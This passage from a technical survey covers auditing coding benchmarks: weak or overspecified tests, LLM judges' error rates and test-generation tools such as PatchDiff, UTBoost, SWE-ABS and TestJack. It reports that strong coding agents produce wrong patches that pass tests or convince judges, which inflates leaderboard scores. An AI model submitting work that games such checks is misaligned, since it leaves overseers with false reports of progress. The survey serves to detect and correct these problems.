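
| Benchmark | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

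As VentureBeat words it, these figures are shares of the correct and the wrong solutions, so they would be estimates of *r* and *a*. The summary on Datacurve's website gives slightly different figures for SWE-Bench Pro, "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", without a denominator. To see why the denominator matters, suppose that half the runs passed. If 24% is a share of the correct solutions, then about 15% of all runs were correct but rejected. If 24% is a share of all runs, then the tests rejected about 37% of the correct solutions. The first reading fits the published wording better, but it isn't certain.

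The estimates also come from only 30 tasks per benchmark, regardless of the number of runs. In the extreme case, where each task's tests reject either all correct solutions or none, the 24% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%. Even then, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two benchmarks.

A lenient judge could produce a high figure even if none of the tests were flawed. Suppose the tests are perfect, half of the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, it accepts 45 correct ones and 15 wrong ones. The tests rightly fail those 15, so they appear to have rejected 15 of 60 correct solutions, or 25%. The low figure for DeepSWE is evidence against this explanation. A judge that lenient should have produced a high figure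 there too, unless wrong solutions to DeepSWE's tasks are easier to recognize.

Datacurve was comparing a competitor's benchmark with its own product, so outside evidence is valuable. For SWE-Bench Pro, that evidence supports Datacurve's result. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, though that is a share of tasks rather than of solutions. For DeepSWE, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that an incomplete version of the gold patch still passed on 36 of 106 tasks. This suggests that the tests have more gaps than Datacurve's 0.3% implies, but it doesn't contradict that figure, because *a* depends on which wrong solutions are tested, and models may rarely leave out the same parts.

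### Judges that accept failed patches

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), the most detailed measurement of judges on SWE-bench, suggests that leniency is a serious problem. It covers patches for the same 250 tasks from 35 public SWE-bench Verified submissions, all made with mini-SWE-agent. Three judges decided whether each patch resolved the issue. They saw the repository's name, the issue and the patch, but not the tests, the gold patch or the test results. The table gives the median across the submissions.

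| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

At these rates, a single acceptance is weak evidence of a flawed test. Suppose 100 solutions fail the tests and 10 of them are correct. A judge with GPT-6 Sol's rates would accept about 8 of the 10 correct solutions and 36 of the 90 wrong ones, so only 18% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. If the judge accepted only 5% of the wrong solutions, the figure would be about 63%. Getting the judge to accept fewer wrong solutions therefore matters more than getting it to accept the last few correct ones.

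The judges accepted failed patches most often on issues that few agents solved, which is where an auditor looks for flaws. Li fitted a line relating each judge's acceptance of failed patches to the share of the other submissions that had solved the issue. On that line, acceptance was higher for an issue that none of the others solved than for one that all of them solved, by 48 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. Adjusting for the agent and the repository reduced the differences to between 20 and 24 points.

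Part of this pattern could come from the tests. Li counts every acceptance of a failed patch as the judge's error, but if the test is overspecified, the judge may be right. Let *h* be the share of failed patches that are correct, *u* the chance that the judge accepts a correct patch, and *v* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of failed patches that it accepts is

*A* = *hu* + (1 − *h*)*v*.

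If the tests are sound, no failed patch is correct, and a judge with *u* = 0.78 and *v* = 0.2 on every task accepts 20% of the failed patches. If 30% of the failed patches are correct, the same judge accepts 37%, even though its judgment is no worse. Overspecified tests lower pass rates, so they should be more common among issues that few agents solve, and *A* should be higher for those issues.

Wrong tests probably don't explain all of the rise in this judge's acceptance rate, from 20% to 59%. If they did, about two thirds of the failed patches on the unsolved issues would have to be correct. Hard tasks may also produce mistakes that are harder to detect.

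Li looked for errors in the tests by having another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of patches. Li gave it the issue, the gold patch, the tests and the submitted patch, but not the test result or the judges' verdicts. Of 175 failed patches that at least two of the three judges had accepted, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 41, or 23%. In 18 of those 41 cases, it noted that the tests might be more specific than the issue. It disputed only two of the 69 failed patches that all three judges had rejected. On this evidence, when a majority of judges accept a failed patch, they are wrong about three times out of four. Unanimous rejections are fairly trustworthy. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human had labeled the patches.

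Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* reports a strikingly similar share. Faros AI sells software for evaluating coding agents, and it tested a judge that scores patches against a checklist for each task. On roughly 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 152 patches failed the tests but scored higher than the average passing patch. A model classified each case with the gold patch and the test results in view:

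- 47% were near misses, which had the right idea but failed on something like a broken import.
- 23% were valid solutions with a different design from the gold patch.
- 21% were incomplete or broken patches that the judge should have caught.
- 7% solved the task but broke existing behavior.

Only the valid solutions with a different design clearly indicate faulty tests. Faros AI also tried flagging every task on which the judge and the tests disagreed, but the disagreements were spread too evenly across tasks to identify the broken ones. An auditor therefore needs to know why the judge accepted a patch as well as how often it accepted patches.

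Adding stronger models to the pool doesn't solve the problem. Li found that on the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of submissions 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. Better models seem to write more convincing wrong patches. Faulty tests probably don't explain the gap, because GPT-5.5 didn't dispute the stronger submissions' failures any more often than those of the weaker ones.

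### Reviewers that reject correct code

Judges can also reject correct programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a task description and a program from one of three function-level benchmarks, and asked whether the program met the description. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one. Jin and Chen compared three prompts, which asked for a verdict alone, a verdict and an explanation, or a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected.

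| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model rejected more correct programs when asked for a fix than when asked for a verdict alone, but the models also accepted fewer buggy programs. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and none with the other two. These models are old and the programs are short, so the rates won't carry over to current judges reading repository patches. Whether the prompt has a similar effect on a new judge is still worth checking.

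Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Nearly half were claims of an error in the program's logic, often without an input that would trigger it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. This second mistake is particularly harmful in an audit, because a judge that adds requirements may accept an overspecified test as correct.

Some of these rejections may have been right. Jin and Chen treated each benchmark's reference solution as correct, but they acknowledge that a reference may represent only one of several valid behaviors, or that a model may have read the description in a different but plausible way. Neither their study nor Li's can therefore fully separate the judge's errors from the benchmark's.

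Li's judges accepted solutions too often, while Jin and Chen's rejected them too often. Much of the difference may come from the kind of wrong solutions each study used. Li's were patches that agents wrote to try to resolve the issue, whereas Jin and Chen's were mostly short functions with a known bug, which is probably easier to spot. The models and prompts also differed. An auditor therefore can't assume which way a new judge will err, and has to measure its errors on solutions like those in the audit.

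### What to show the judge

The studies gave their judges different information:

| Judge | Tests | Gold patch | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's three judges | No | No | No |
| Li's reviewing model, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dan and colleagues' failure audit | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Faros AI's classifying model | Results only | Yes | Yes |

Seeing the gold patch can help a judge notice what the submitted patch missed, such as a second place in the code that needed the same change. But the judge may also treat the gold patch as the only right answer and reject the valid alternatives that the audit is meant to find. On the vuls task, a judge that saw the gold patch remove `.app` might conclude that removing it was required.

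In Li's study, GPT-5.5 was shown the gold patch and agreed with the tests on 134 of the 175 failed patches that most of the three other judges had accepted. It may have found real faults, or it may have been biased toward the developers' solution. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because GPT-5.5 was a different model from the other judges and the sample included only patches that most of them had accepted.

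Telling the judge that a patch failed gives it a reason to search for a fault, and a judge that searches hard enough may invent one. But the auditor can't ask whose fault a failure was without revealing that there was one. A sensible compromise is to reveal the information in stages and record the verdict at each stage:

1. The judge sees the specification, the surrounding code and the patch, and decides whether the patch is correct.
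2. It sees the failing assertion and decides whether the specification or existing code requires the expected value.
3. It sees the gold patch and says whether this changes either answer, and why.

If the judge changes its verdict at the third stage because the rejected patch doesn't meet a stated requirement, the gold patch has been useful. If the only reason for the change is that the two patches behave differently, the auditor should keep the earlier verdict and investigate the difference.

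The agent's own account of its work seems to matter less. Li randomly added the agent's final message to some prompts, expecting it to persuade the judges. Their acceptance rate for failed patches changed by −1.5 to +0.6 percentage points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Li didn't test showing judges the full record of a run, which Dan and colleagues' judge read.

The standard a judge applies also depends on how the question is worded. In a separate experiment on customer-service conversations, Li asked the judges whether the agent had followed the company's policy, while the benchmark checked only the final state of a database. GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the conversations that passed the benchmark. Many of its explanations cited a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which the benchmark doesn't check. A judge asked whether a patch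 is ready to merge may likewise reject it for its style or missing documentation. The auditor should ask only whether the patch does what the specification requires.

### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to ask the judge for evidence that the auditor can check. When the judge rejects a patch, it should quote the requirement that the patch violates and give an input that shows the violation, so the auditor can run the patch on that input. When the judge accepts a patch, it should list each stated requirement and point to the code that meets it. The auditor should give little weight to a claim such as "the logic is incomplete" if it comes without a quotation or an input.

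Jin and Chen reduce wrong rejections by running the code. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on new tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. If both versions pass and behave alike, or if only the original passes, the filter overturns the rejection. The filter reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model.

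An auditor can't use this filter unchanged because it relies on the benchmark's tests, which the rejected solutions have already failed. The new tests can still help, but they may be overspecified too. When Zhang and colleagues had ordinary coding agents write tests without seeing any solution, the finished tests erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. The auditor should confirm that the specification supports a counterexample's expected result before counting it against a patch.

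Mixing in patches of known quality, without telling the judge which ones they are, also helps. If the judge rejects the gold patch, either the judge is too strict or the gold patch is wrong. Faros AI used the gold patch to test its checklist, treating a bad score as a fault in the checklist. For known failures, the auditor can use an empty patch or a gold patch with a necessary line removed. Zhang and colleagues built similar examples for SWE-bench Verified, but checked them first, because removing a line doesn't always break the fix.

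These artificial failures are probably easier to spot than a strong model's mistakes. The auditor should therefore also include failed patches from tasks whose tests people have checked and found fair, preferably patches written by the same models as the pool. The share of these patches that the judge accepts is a direct estimate of *v*. Error rates measured on a different set of models can be misleading. When Li used a judge's error rates on one version of an agent to correct the scores for the next version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

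An auditor can also use behavioral clusters to check the judge. If the judge accepts one solution and rejects another from the same cluster, either it has made a mistake or the clustering inputs missed a difference. On django-16667, an auditor could submit several of the thirteen similar patches and see whether the verdicts match. Repeating the same request is a weaker check because it only measures how stable the judge is. When Li had three judges assess 100 patches a second time, each gave the same verdict on 86 to 91 of them.

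Judges can give consistent verdicts because they misread the task in the same way. A judge that mistakes the HumanEval task about nested brackets for the familiar exercise of balancing them will accept the same wrong solutions every time, and a judge from another model family may do the same. To catch this, the auditor can ask the judge to work out the expected result for the failing input from the specification alone, before it sees any solution. If the judge's answer matches the test but it later accepts a solution that returns something else, a person should read the task.

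## When solutions pass the tests and disagree with each other

In the median example, two of the five solutions that pass the hidden tests return 3 for the list [4, 1, 3, 2], while the other three return the correct 2.5. The tests miss the error because their only non-empty list has three numbers.

When two accepted solutions give different outputs for a valid input, and the specification allows only one correct output, at least one of the solutions is wrong. An auditor can therefore tell that the test suite is weak without knowing which output is right. Such a disagreement is stronger evidence of a problem with the tests than agreement among rejected solutions, which may share a mistake.

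The same reasoning gives a minimum number of wrong solutions. On an input with only one correct result, at most one group of agreeing solutions can be right. If the tests accept *n* solutions and the largest group contains *g* of them, at least *n* − *g* are wrong. In the example, at least 5 − 3 = 2 solutions are wrong, and more are wrong if the largest group is.

The gold patch also passes the tests, so an auditor can compare passing solutions even when only one model-written solution passes. The tests may be weak even if no difference appears, because the passing solutions may all be wrong in the same way.

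### When a difference is harmless

Some specifications allow several results. If a task asks for any shortest route between two towns, two solutions can return different routes and both be right.

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats a difference from a reference solution as strong evidence of an error only if the task permits the input and its stated requirement determines what the program should do with it. Before calling a test suite weak, the auditor should therefore find the sentence in the specification that determines the result. In a repository task, the code's existing behavior can also determine it, since a bug fix shouldn't break features that the issue doesn't mention.

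### PatchDiff

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for such differences on SWE-bench Verified. They took the 877 accepted patches from the coding agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another test file covers. Wang and colleagues started by running all the test files in each project, ignoring tests of coding conventions and tests that gave unstable results with the gold patch. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed. This check requires no new tests, so it is a good first step for an auditor.

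To find differences that the developers' tests don't cover, they built PatchDiff, which compares each accepted patch with the gold patch:

1. It skips patches that are identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code in the fewest steps.
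3. For each function, it gives the model GPT-4o mini both patches and the relevant code, and asks for ten test files that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, it has the model correct those tests so that the gold patch passes. It repeats this step at most twice.
5. It discards tests that exercise other functions and runs the rest 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if one patch passes all 20 runs and the other fails at least one.

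PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The developers' own tests had rejected 68 of the 877. PatchDiff found a difference for 45 of those and missed the other 23, a third of the patches already known to be wrong. A stronger model would probably miss fewer.

Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong, 4 to be correct and 51 to be uncertain. Half of the 22 wrong patches broke existing behavior, and six fixed only part of the problem.

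One of the wrong patches was for sympy-22714, an issue in which creating a point with ordinary coordinates raises the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when automatic evaluation is off. CodeStory's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off, which stops the false error but also lets imaginary coordinates through. PatchDiff's test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the gold patch rejects and CodeStory's patch accepts. The original code already prohibited such points, so rejecting them is clearly correct.

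Two of the four correct patches differed from the gold patch only because the gold patch included changes unrelated to the issue. In the other two cases, PatchDiff's tests used invalid inputs.

### What the uncertain patches say about the gold patch

The 51 uncertain patches, two thirds of the sample, differ from the gold patch in details that the issue doesn't settle. In matplotlib-25311, for example, saving a figure with Python's pickle module crashes because the figure's canvas attribute can't be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out, so it is missing when the figure is loaded again, whereas the gold patch keeps it available after loading. Both patches stop the crash, which is what the issue asks for.

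The estimate of how many accepted patches are wrong depends largely on how one counts these cases. Counting only the confirmed errors in the sample gives an estimate of about 74 wrong patches among the 260 (260 × 22/77). Adding the 23 that only the developers' tests caught gives 97 of 877, or 11%, which is the estimate Wang and colleagues report. Counting all the uncertain patches as wrong too would raise the total to about 270, or 31%.

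The higher figure treats the gold patch as the standard. That seems unfair, because the models have no way to predict which details its developers chose. If the specification is the standard, a patch that differs from the gold patch only in details the specification leaves open isn't wrong. Some of the 51 may still violate a requirement that the reviewers couldn't find, so 11% is probably somewhat low.

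The uncertain patches also show why an auditor shouldn't add a test to the benchmark just because it distinguishes a patch from the gold patch. Accepting CodeStory's patch may be a mistake, but a test that requires the canvas to remain available would reject it, probably wrongly, since the issue doesn't require that behavior.

### UTBoost

PatchDiff writes tests to distinguish between two particular patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead generates additional tests for each task and runs them on all the accepted patches. GPT-4o reads the issue, the original tests and a list of the project's files. It chooses the files, functions and lines where new tests belong, then writes the tests. If the gold patch and an accepted patch get different results, two of the researchers review the tests and the patches.

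The task seaborn-3010 is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, *x* and *y*. The original test has missing values in both. A patch by an IBM agent removes the missing values from each input separately and raises an error if their lengths then differ. It passes the original test but fails a new one in which only *x* has a missing value. The issue covers this case, so the patch is wrong.

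UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. On the 26 Verified tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of 584 previously accepted patches (15.7%), and on the 23 Lite tasks they rejected 170 of 599 (28.4%). These percentages are high partly because they exclude accepted patches for the other tasks.

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the script that reads the test logs. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description on the next, and the script recorded the description as the test's name. Correcting this and similar faults changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches, almost half of the 169 that the new tests and the corrected script rejected together. An auditor should check that the grader reads the logs correctly before writing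 new tests.

The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 systems on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on the Lite one. On Verified, Amazon Q Developer had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both scored 53.6%.

### SWE-ABS

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, rejected many more patches. It uses GPT-5 to generate tests in two stages.

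In the first stage, the model writes tests from the issue, the gold patch and the original tests. It then looks for tests that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general. Next, SWE-ABS identifies the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run some of these lines, the model writes more tests to reach them.

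The second stage uses *mutants*, which are altered versions of the gold patch. The model writes mutants that are subtly wrong but pass the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and behaves differently from the gold patch. If a wrong mutant passes all the current tests, the model writes a test to reject it. If a mutant is equivalent to the gold patch but fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

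Yu and colleagues ran the resulting tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), across 251 of the 500 tasks. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, across 10 tasks.

The top system, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro took first place with 65.4%. All 30 systems changed rank, but the scores are so close together that small changes can reorder them. UTBoost's tests lowered scores by an average of only 0.7 percentage points and still changed 24 of the 30 ranks. The correlation between the old and new rankings is a better measure of how much the overall order changed. It was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with SWE-ABS's, where 1 means that the order is unchanged.

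Yu and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 tasks had overspecified tests, which required behavior specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of the 11,041, so nearly a quarter of the reported rejections depend on tests that needed correction.

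Even the corrected tests may reject some permissible behavior. In django-10973, the task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The gold patch converts the password to a string, but 25 accepted patches don't, so they fail when a new test supplies a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't strings. It's debatable whether a number is a permitted input, so a reviewer could reasonably have classified these patches as uncertain. SWE-ABS has no such category and counts every rejected patch as wrong.

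The first set of generated tests rejected patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines not yet run raised this to 198, and then adding tests aimed at mutants, which are versions of the code with small deliberate errors, raised it to 251. Targeting specific errors therefore helped more than running the remaining lines.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the top system scored 33 points lower than on Verified. The new tests rejected at least one accepted patch on 97 of the 150 tasks.

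### Programming contests

Contest platforms provide much larger pools of accepted solutions. *Who Judges the Judge* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) examined 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems and found 3,440 bugs, with wrong solutions for 43.4% of the problems. If each bug belongs to a different solution, only about 0.6% of the accepted solutions were wrong, so many problems can have weak tests even when few accepted solutions are wrong.

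Code coverage failed to reveal most of these weaknesses. For 88.2% of the wrong solutions, the platform's tests ran every line of the program, and for 78.9% they also tried every branch. For 32.5%, the tests even had a perfect mutation score, meaning they detected every small artificial change to the program. An auditor therefore can't assume that a test suite with full coverage is strong.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the most thorough procedure for confirming that an accepted solution is wrong in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*. They examined 20,375 accepted submissions to 106 problems on AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform. Coding agents wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. The agents saw the problem statement and one accepted solution, but not the official tests or the submissions being audited.

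To find the right output for each input, Xie and colleagues ran eight independently written accepted solutions and took the result they agreed on. They treated any submission that gave a different output or crashed as possibly wrong. If the right output was in dispute, they used a brute-force program, which tries every possibility and is slow but simple enough to trust.

Xie and colleagues also had to show that each input was permitted. For each problem, a model wrote a *validator*, a program that checks an input against the limits in the problem statement. The model didn't see the inputs that had exposed wrong submissions, so it couldn't adapt the validator to them. They used a validator only if it accepted every official test input and rejected an empty input.

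The table shows what happened to the suspects found by one agent, OpenAI's Codex.

| Step | Suspects left |
|---|---|
| Codex's inputs exposed an error that the official tests missed | 746 |
| Remove submissions that the official tests stop for taking too long | 736 |
| Remove failures that didn't recur | 729 |
| Remove submissions that a larger group of accepted solutions supported | 604 |
| Remove harmless rounding differences | 589 |

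The fourth step shows that a small reference group can be wrong. For each suspect, Xie and colleagues checked the eight reference solutions against a sample of 80 accepted submissions. For 125 suspects, most of the sample agreed with the suspect. All but two of the 125 came from a single problem, where a check of all 200 submissions in the pool confirmed that the eight reference solutions were wrong. Without the larger comparison, these 125 suspects, 17% of the 729, would have been false alarms.

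The remaining 589 submissions are 2.9% of the total and cover 74 of the 106 problems. Four other agents found more, bringing the number of wrong submissions to 906. Xie and colleagues dropped another 1,094 suspects because the validators rejected every input that exposed them. Without this check, they would have reported more than twice as many wrong submissions.

Next, they audited the reference answers by having a model write new solutions to the problems behind the 589 findings without seeing the expected outputs. The audit found no wrong reference answers. On one problem, the new solution contained the same misreading of the statement as the wrong submissions, and a brute-force check caught the mistake. One of the researchers also reviewed 203 of the 906 findings and overturned none.

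Reference groups are riskier when models write the solutions. In a separate experiment on recent Codeforces problems, Xie and colleagues used three accepted human solutions to set the expected outputs, then had a group of model-written solutions vote on the output for each input. For 15 of 1,795 inputs, a different answer got more votes than the expected one, and the human solutions were right in all 15 cases.

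Much of this procedure relies on contest problems having exact input limits in the statement, many human solutions, and usually one correct output. Xie and colleagues excluded problems with several valid answers. Repository tasks rarely have such precise limits or many independent human solutions. An auditor can still apply the idea behind the validator by deciding which inputs the specification permits before seeing which ones make the solutions disagree.

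### TestJack

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of audit to repository tasks and applies it to 4,487 accepted solutions from five benchmarks. For each solution, an agent using GPT-5.5 lists the requirements in the task's instructions and writes tests for any that the solution may violate. It keeps a test only if the gold patch passes it and the solution fails it. A second agent then decides from the instructions alone whether they require what the test checks.

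When a requirement is only implied, TestJack uses the other accepted solutions as evidence of what a reader could infer. If most models' solutions leave out an unstated behavior, it attributes the omission to the instructions and doesn't count the solution as wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have shared a misreading, or may have recognized the requirement and ignored it.

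TestJack rejected 1,545 of the accepted solutions, or 34.4%. Counting them as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Accepted solutions | Rejected by TestJack |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |

One rejected solution was for a SWE-Bench Pro task from Open Library, an online book catalog. The code must move readers' notes from one book record to another and report how many it couldn't move because of a conflict. The solution always reports 1 when a conflict occurs, and it passes the official test because that test has only one conflict. The gold patch counts the conflicts, so the two report different numbers when there is more than one. The solution also cancels the whole move after a conflict,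 while the gold patch still moves the other notes.

The DeepSWE result is hard to reconcile with Datacurve's estimate in the previous section that the benchmark's tests accept only 0.3% of wrong solutions. Yao and colleagues had 6,236 solutions to DeepSWE tasks. The official tests failed 3,388 of them, and TestJack rejected 1,240 of those that passed. If all 4,628 of these solutions were wrong, the official tests accepted 27% of the wrong solutions. The two audits probably used different standards for what counts as wrong. Datacurve's judge assessed whether a patch solved the problem, whereas TestJack searched each patch for any violated requirement, so it may have counted faults that a developer would consider minor. A model also made TestJack's final decisions, so some of its rejections may be mistaken.

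Estimates for SWE-bench Verified vary too:

| Method | Accepted patches | Share judged wrong | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 877 | About 11%, estimated from a sample | Human reviewers, with uncertain patches not counted as wrong |
| UTBoost's tests | 11,041 | 1% | New tests |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 20%, or 15% without 53 tasks | New tests, some corrected by hand |
| TestJack | 805 | 8% | New tests that a model checked against the instructions |

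The patches came from different models, so these figures don't measure the same thing. TestJack's 805 patches all came from GPT-5.6-sol, which may make fewer mistakes than the older systems or have memorized more of the merged fixes. The standard of proof also affects the figures. The two methods that don't count differences the specification leaves open give lower figures than SWE-ABS. UTBoost has the lowest figure because it found so few weak tasks.

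TestJack also gives clear examples of arbitrary behavior in gold patches. One DeepSWE task is to send an alert when a website recovers after a set number of successful checks, and to report the current count of successes. When the required number is two, all seven accepted solutions report 2 at recovery, while the gold patch resets the counter first and reports 0. The instructions don't say when to reset the counter, so TestJack doesn't reject the seven solutions. An auditor who compared only one of them with the gold patch might have thought that solution was wrong.

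Auditing every solution is expensive, so Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper method on three of the benchmarks. It starts by writing tests for requirements that the official tests seem to miss, then audits up to three randomly chosen solutions per task. When a test exposes an error in one solution, the method runs that test on all the other accepted solutions. The method found 72% of the solutions that the full audit had rejected, at about 15% of the cost. The tests written before any solution was examined found only 13%, which suggests that examining solutions is worth the effort.

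The cheaper version also rejected many solutions that the full audit had accepted, and only 49% of its 1,863 rejections matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues mainly blame vague instructions, which they found in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. The full audit may also have missed some errors, since it makes a limited number of attempts on each solution. Because one reused test can reject dozens of solutions, a reviewer should check each test against the specification before the auditor runs it on the whole pool.

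## Combining the evidence into a flaw score

By this stage an auditor has clusters, judge verdicts and test logs for hundreds of tasks, but usually has time to check only some of the tasks by hand. A *flaw score* combines the evidence on each task into one number, so the auditor can rank tasks by how likely their tests or gold patches are to be wrong.

### Published scores

No published score appears to combine behavioral clusters with rejected solutions that a judge considers correct. The published scores for coding tasks come from a model's reading of the task. Aggarwal and Hu, for example, rate each task from 1 (fine) to 4 (significantly overspecified).

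Lu and colleagues had a model read each task's issue, gold patch and tests, and score the tests from 0 to 100. The score depends on how strong the assertions are, whether they avoid implementation details, whether the tests fail on the unpatched code, and whether they are relevant to the issue. With a threshold of 80, they kept 461 of 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, 278 of 300 from SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 of 113 from DeepSWE. A low score could mean that the tests are too weak or too specific, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

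The closest published method that uses solutions is the failure audit by Dan and colleagues. It flags a task when the tests reject a patch that fits a reasonable reading of the instructions. The flag is either yes or no, so a task with one such patch counts the same as a task with four. Outside coding, Land and Bikel rank questions using only models' existing answers, and a benchmark's maintainers can recompute the ranking whenever stronger models are released.

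The scores worked out below are therefore illustrations. They use signals from the earlier sections, but the weights and rates are invented.

### Six signals

The median example has 12 solutions; the tests reject seven and accept five. Suppose a judge accepts all seven rejected solutions, and the gold patch behaves like solutions 8 to 10.

| Signal | Calculation | Median example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rejected cluster | Solutions in it / all solutions | 7/12 |
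| Model families in that cluster | Families with a solution in it / all families | 2/3 |
| Rejected solutions judged correct | Rejected solutions that the judge accepts / all rejected solutions | 7/7 |
| Concentration of failures | Rejected solutions that fail the most commonly failed assertion / all rejected solutions | 7/7 |
| Accepted clusters | Number of clusters among the accepted solutions, using only inputs whose results the specification settles | 2 |
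| Distance of the gold patch | 1 − functional overlap between the gold patch and the largest cluster | 1/5 |

The first four signals help to detect tests that reject correct solutions. Concentration is one of them because an overspecified test often requires one unstated detail, so otherwise correct solutions all fail at the same place. Wrong solutions should fail in more varied ways. The auditor has to count failed assertions rather than failed tests, because most SWE-bench tasks have only one evaluation test, and every solution that fails only the evaluation tests therefore fails the same one. Assertion counts can still miss later failures, since a test usually stops at its first failed assertion.

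More than one accepted cluster points to a weak test suite. The gold patch belongs in this count too.

The last signal uses the overlap formula from To and colleagues, and its meaning depends on which inputs cause the difference. In the median example, the gold patch differs from the largest cluster only on the empty list, which the specification doesn't mention, and this suggests an overspecified test. A difference on [4, 1, 3, 2] would suggest that either the gold patch or the cluster is wrong. The auditor should therefore calculate the distance separately for inputs whose output the specification settles and inputs it leaves open.

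Fractions with small denominators can mislead. If the tests reject one solution and the judge accepts it, the third signal is 100%, the same as if the tests reject 20 solutions and the judge accepts them all. Adding one to the numerator and two to the denominator gives 67% for the single solution and 95% for the 20, which better reflects the amount of evidence.

### Why false rejection and false acceptance need separate scores

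If every solution passes, none are rejected, so the first four signals are zero or undefined. Such a task would rank low on a single score that summed all six signals, even if its accepted solutions fell into five clusters. The two flaws can also occur together, as in the median task.

Disagreement between accepted solutions is also stronger evidence than agreement among rejected ones, so the false-acceptance score can be simple. One option is to divide the minimum number of wrong solutions, worked out as in the previous section, by the number of accepted solutions. This gives 2/5 in the median example.

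Some of these disagreements are spurious, so someone still has to check the inputs. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) reports that, in its dataset, 24% of the solutions that passed the unit tests behaved differently from the reference. It used a model to filter out counterexamples that broke an unstated precondition or exposed only an unimportant difference, such as the order of a list.

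Combining signals matters more for false rejection, where no single signal settles the question.

### A weighted sum

The simplest combination multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. With invented weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 for the first four signals, the median task scores

0.3 × 7/12 + 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84.

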